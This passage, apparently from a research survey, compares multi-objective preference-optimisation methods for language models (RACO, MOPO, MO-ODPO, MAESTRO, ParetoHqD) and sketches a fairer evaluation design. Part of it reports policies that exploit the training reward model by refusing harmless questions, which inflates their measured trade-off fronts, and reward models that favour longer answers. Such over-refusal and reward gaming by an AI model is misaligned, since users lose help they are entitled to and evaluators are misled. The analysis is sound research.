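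The direction *u* comes from a mixture of the gradients. RACO caps each objective's share of the mixture at its weight, to stop the correction from favouring an objective the user cares little about, and then rescales the result to length 1. If the shares are 10% helpfulness and 90% harmlessness, the cap reduces harmlessness to 20%, so it makes up two-thirds of the capped mixture instead of nine-tenths. In the example above, though, the mixture is entirely harmlessness, so rescaling cancels the effect of the cap.

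Chen and colleagues prove that any point RACO converges to is a critical point of the ordinary weighted loss, meaning that no small step can reduce that loss to first order. RACO therefore changes the path of training, and may change which critical point training reaches, but its solutions are still critical points of the same loss. The theorem also covers only the loss on logged pairs, and the coverage results for DPO showed that a low loss on those pairs doesn't control the probability of other responses.

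In tests on BeaverTails, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of two other offline methods, giving priority to harmlessness. Across four models, three weightings and both competitors, RACO won more than half the time in 18 of 24 comparisons. Its highest win rate was 79% against AMoPO, which also combines several preference losses, when both were tested with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and a helpfulness weight of 0.2.

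Many of these differences may be noise. All 24 win rates are consistent with a test on 83 prompts, with ties counted as half a win. If that was the sample size, each win rate has a margin of error of about 11 points, so only nine of the 24 results clearly favour RACO and none clearly favours a competitor.

### Setting floors instead of weights

A developer may find it easier to state a minimum for harmlessness than a weight. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, propose a method called MOPO that maximises one primary objective while keeping the others above a floor:

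$$\max_\pi\; P_{\text{main}}(\pi \succ \mu) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_k(\pi \succ \mu) \ge b_k.$$

Here *P*_k(π ≻ μ) is the probability that a response from the new policy beats one from the behaviour policy on objective *k*, and *b*_k is the floor. If the win rate on a secondary objective falls below its floor, the algorithm gives that objective more weight, much as PEDI does. It also uses pessimistic estimates for the secondary objectives. It reweights the logged data, within a limit, to make their estimated win rates as low as possible, and requires even these estimates to meet the floors. The final policy learns by imitating logged responses in proportion to the resulting importance weights.

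These floors are relative to the logged responses. A harmlessness floor of 0.5 requires new responses to win at least half of their comparisons with logged ones, which is a weak requirement if the logged responses are dangerous.

Developers usually don't know which floors are achievable, so the practical version of the algorithm also resets each floor at regular intervals to a fraction of the current policy's estimated win rate. Suppose the fraction is 0.9 and the harmlessness win rate starts at 0.7. If that rate fell to its floor before every update, it could drop to about 0.41 after five updates without ever violating the constraint in force. A developer with a fixed safety requirement would need to keep the harmlessness floor constant.

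Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. With three objectives, MOPO scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness, beating three of the four other multi-objective methods on every objective. The fourth, Rewards-in-Context, scored 0.18, 0.07 and 0.20, slightly more harmless but much less helpful. Training for helpfulness alone raised that score to 0.76 but reduced harmlessness to −0.23.

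### What the comparisons hold constant

The five methods' results are hard to compare because the experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Method | New responses in training | Base model | Main graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MO-ODPO | Throughout | PaLM 2 XS and XXS | Training reward models, Gemini |
| MAESTRO | Throughout | Llama 2 7B | Training and held-out reward models |
| ParetoHqD | In the second stage | Llama 2 7B | The reward models that selected the data |
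| RACO | None | Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 | Separate judge models, GPT-5.1 |
| MOPO | None | phi-1.5 | Reward models |

Within each paper, the researchers matched some of these factors. Gupta and colleagues used the same base models throughout and roughly matched computing time, although two passes of MO-ODPO took about 18% longer than two passes of reinforcement learning. They ran each experiment only once. Lee and colleagues gave all methods the same base model and training data. One of RACO's two competitors is DPO on the weighted loss, which is RACO without the correction, so comparing the two isolates the correction's effect well.

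Other comparisons are less even. Gu and colleagues evaluated ParetoHqD at 11 weightings but two of its competitors at only five, and extra points can raise hypervolume but never lower it. Training also seems to have gone badly for the competitors. Four of the five produced broken responses more than 30% of the time, compared with 19% for Llama 2 7B before any of this training. ParetoHqD's better results show that it avoided a serious failure, but not that it would beat well-tuned versions of its competitors.

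Two of the papers report opposite rankings of the same two methods. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, Rewards-in-Context had a higher hypervolume than Rewarded Soups, 0.63 against 0.36. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, Rewarded Soups had the higher value, 8.79 against 6.60. The scales differ, but the rankings should be comparable. Both papers used Llama 2 7B and the same two reward models, but the datasets and some training details differed, and one of these differences was enough to reverse the ranking.

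MO-ODPO's results didn't carry over to a new setting either. Lee and colleagues reimplemented it on Llama 2 7B, training only a small set of added parameters, and tried several learning rates and distributions of weightings. The model behaved almost the same at every weighting, even after four passes through the data. Lee and colleagues attribute this to their setting rather than to the method, since Gupta and colleagues had trained all the parameters of a different model.

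These experiments provide little evidence about whether online training finds better compromises than offline training. Chen and colleagues chose to compare RACO only with offline methods. Gupta and colleagues compared MO-ODPO with MODPO, an offline method that trains a separate model for each weighting. MODPO had a strong front on the assistant task but did poorly on summarisation, perhaps because the labels for the two objectives came from very different datasets. But the two methods differ in their training formulas, number of models and total computing time, so the source of the responses may not explain the gap.

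### When the training reward model also grades

A policy trained on a reward model's scores can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. If the same reward model is then used to evaluate the policy, this exploitation raises its scores and looks like improvement.

Lee and colleagues graded existing responses with reward models not used in training. With a high weight on harmlessness, models trained on one dataset refused to answer harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but the held-out one gave them low scores.

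Such refusals can make a front look wider than it is. Suppose one policy refuses only dangerous questions, and both people and the reward model score it at (0.6, 0.9). Another policy refuses everything. The reward model scores it at (0.3, 1.0), but people consider it no safer than the first and score it at (0.3, 0.9). Adding the second policy raises the hypervolume from 0.54 to 0.57 under the reward model's scores, but adds nothing under people's scores because the first policy dominates it.

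The choice of reward model can also determine how large a trade-off there is to measure. When Lee and colleagues used a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at every weighting, and even models trained separately for each weighting differed only slightly.

Response length causes a similar problem, because reward models often favour longer answers. Gupta and colleagues subtracted 0.002 points per token, or 0.1 points for every 50 tokens, from scores that lay between about 0 and 1. MO-ODPO's front still dominated the others, but the fronts were much closer together. Part of MO-ODPO's original lead therefore came with longer responses, though a longer answer may also be more useful.

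Held-out reward models reduce the risk. When Lee and colleagues used them, MAESTRO still had the best front, while the front of Rewards-in-Context shrank sharply. This is good evidence that MAESTRO's lead doesn't depend on the quirks of two reward models. But different reward models can make the same mistakes if they were trained on similar data, and a language model judge may favour long or confident answers. Human ratings would be a more direct test of what users value.

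### A fairer test

To find out what online training adds, researchers could train three versions of the same system:

| Version | Responses in the training pairs | Human labels for the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | From the log | All on logged responses |
| Fresh samples | From the current model | All on logged responses |
| Fresh samples and labels | From the current model | Half on logged responses, half on the current model's |

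The reward models would choose the preferred response in every pair, and each version would use the same total number of human labels. Comparing the offline version with the fresh-samples version would show the effect of the source of the responses, while comparing the two versions with fresh samples would show the effect of asking people about the model's new behaviour. Swamy and colleagues made the first comparison for a single objective, but a test with several objectives would also need to measure compromises between them.

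All three versions should use the same base model, prompts, training formula, computing time, distribution of weightings and limit on drift from the reference policy. Each version should get the same amount of tuning and several runs. The researchers should also repeat the test with two logs, one with a full range of responses and one with all the partial answers removed. If online training helps by finding compromises missing from the log, its advantage should be larger with the second log.

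People who don't know which version wrote each response should then judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% probability takes about 780 comparisons, so testing two objectives at 11 weightings would take about 17,000 for each pair of versions. Testing fewer weightings would reduce that number, but the test should include some near the middle, where a model that only switches between full answers and refusals would do worst.

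If people judge one version more helpful but less harmless than another at the same stated weighting, the two may be at different points on the same front. The researchers could adjust the weightings until people judge the versions equally harmless and then compare their helpfulness.
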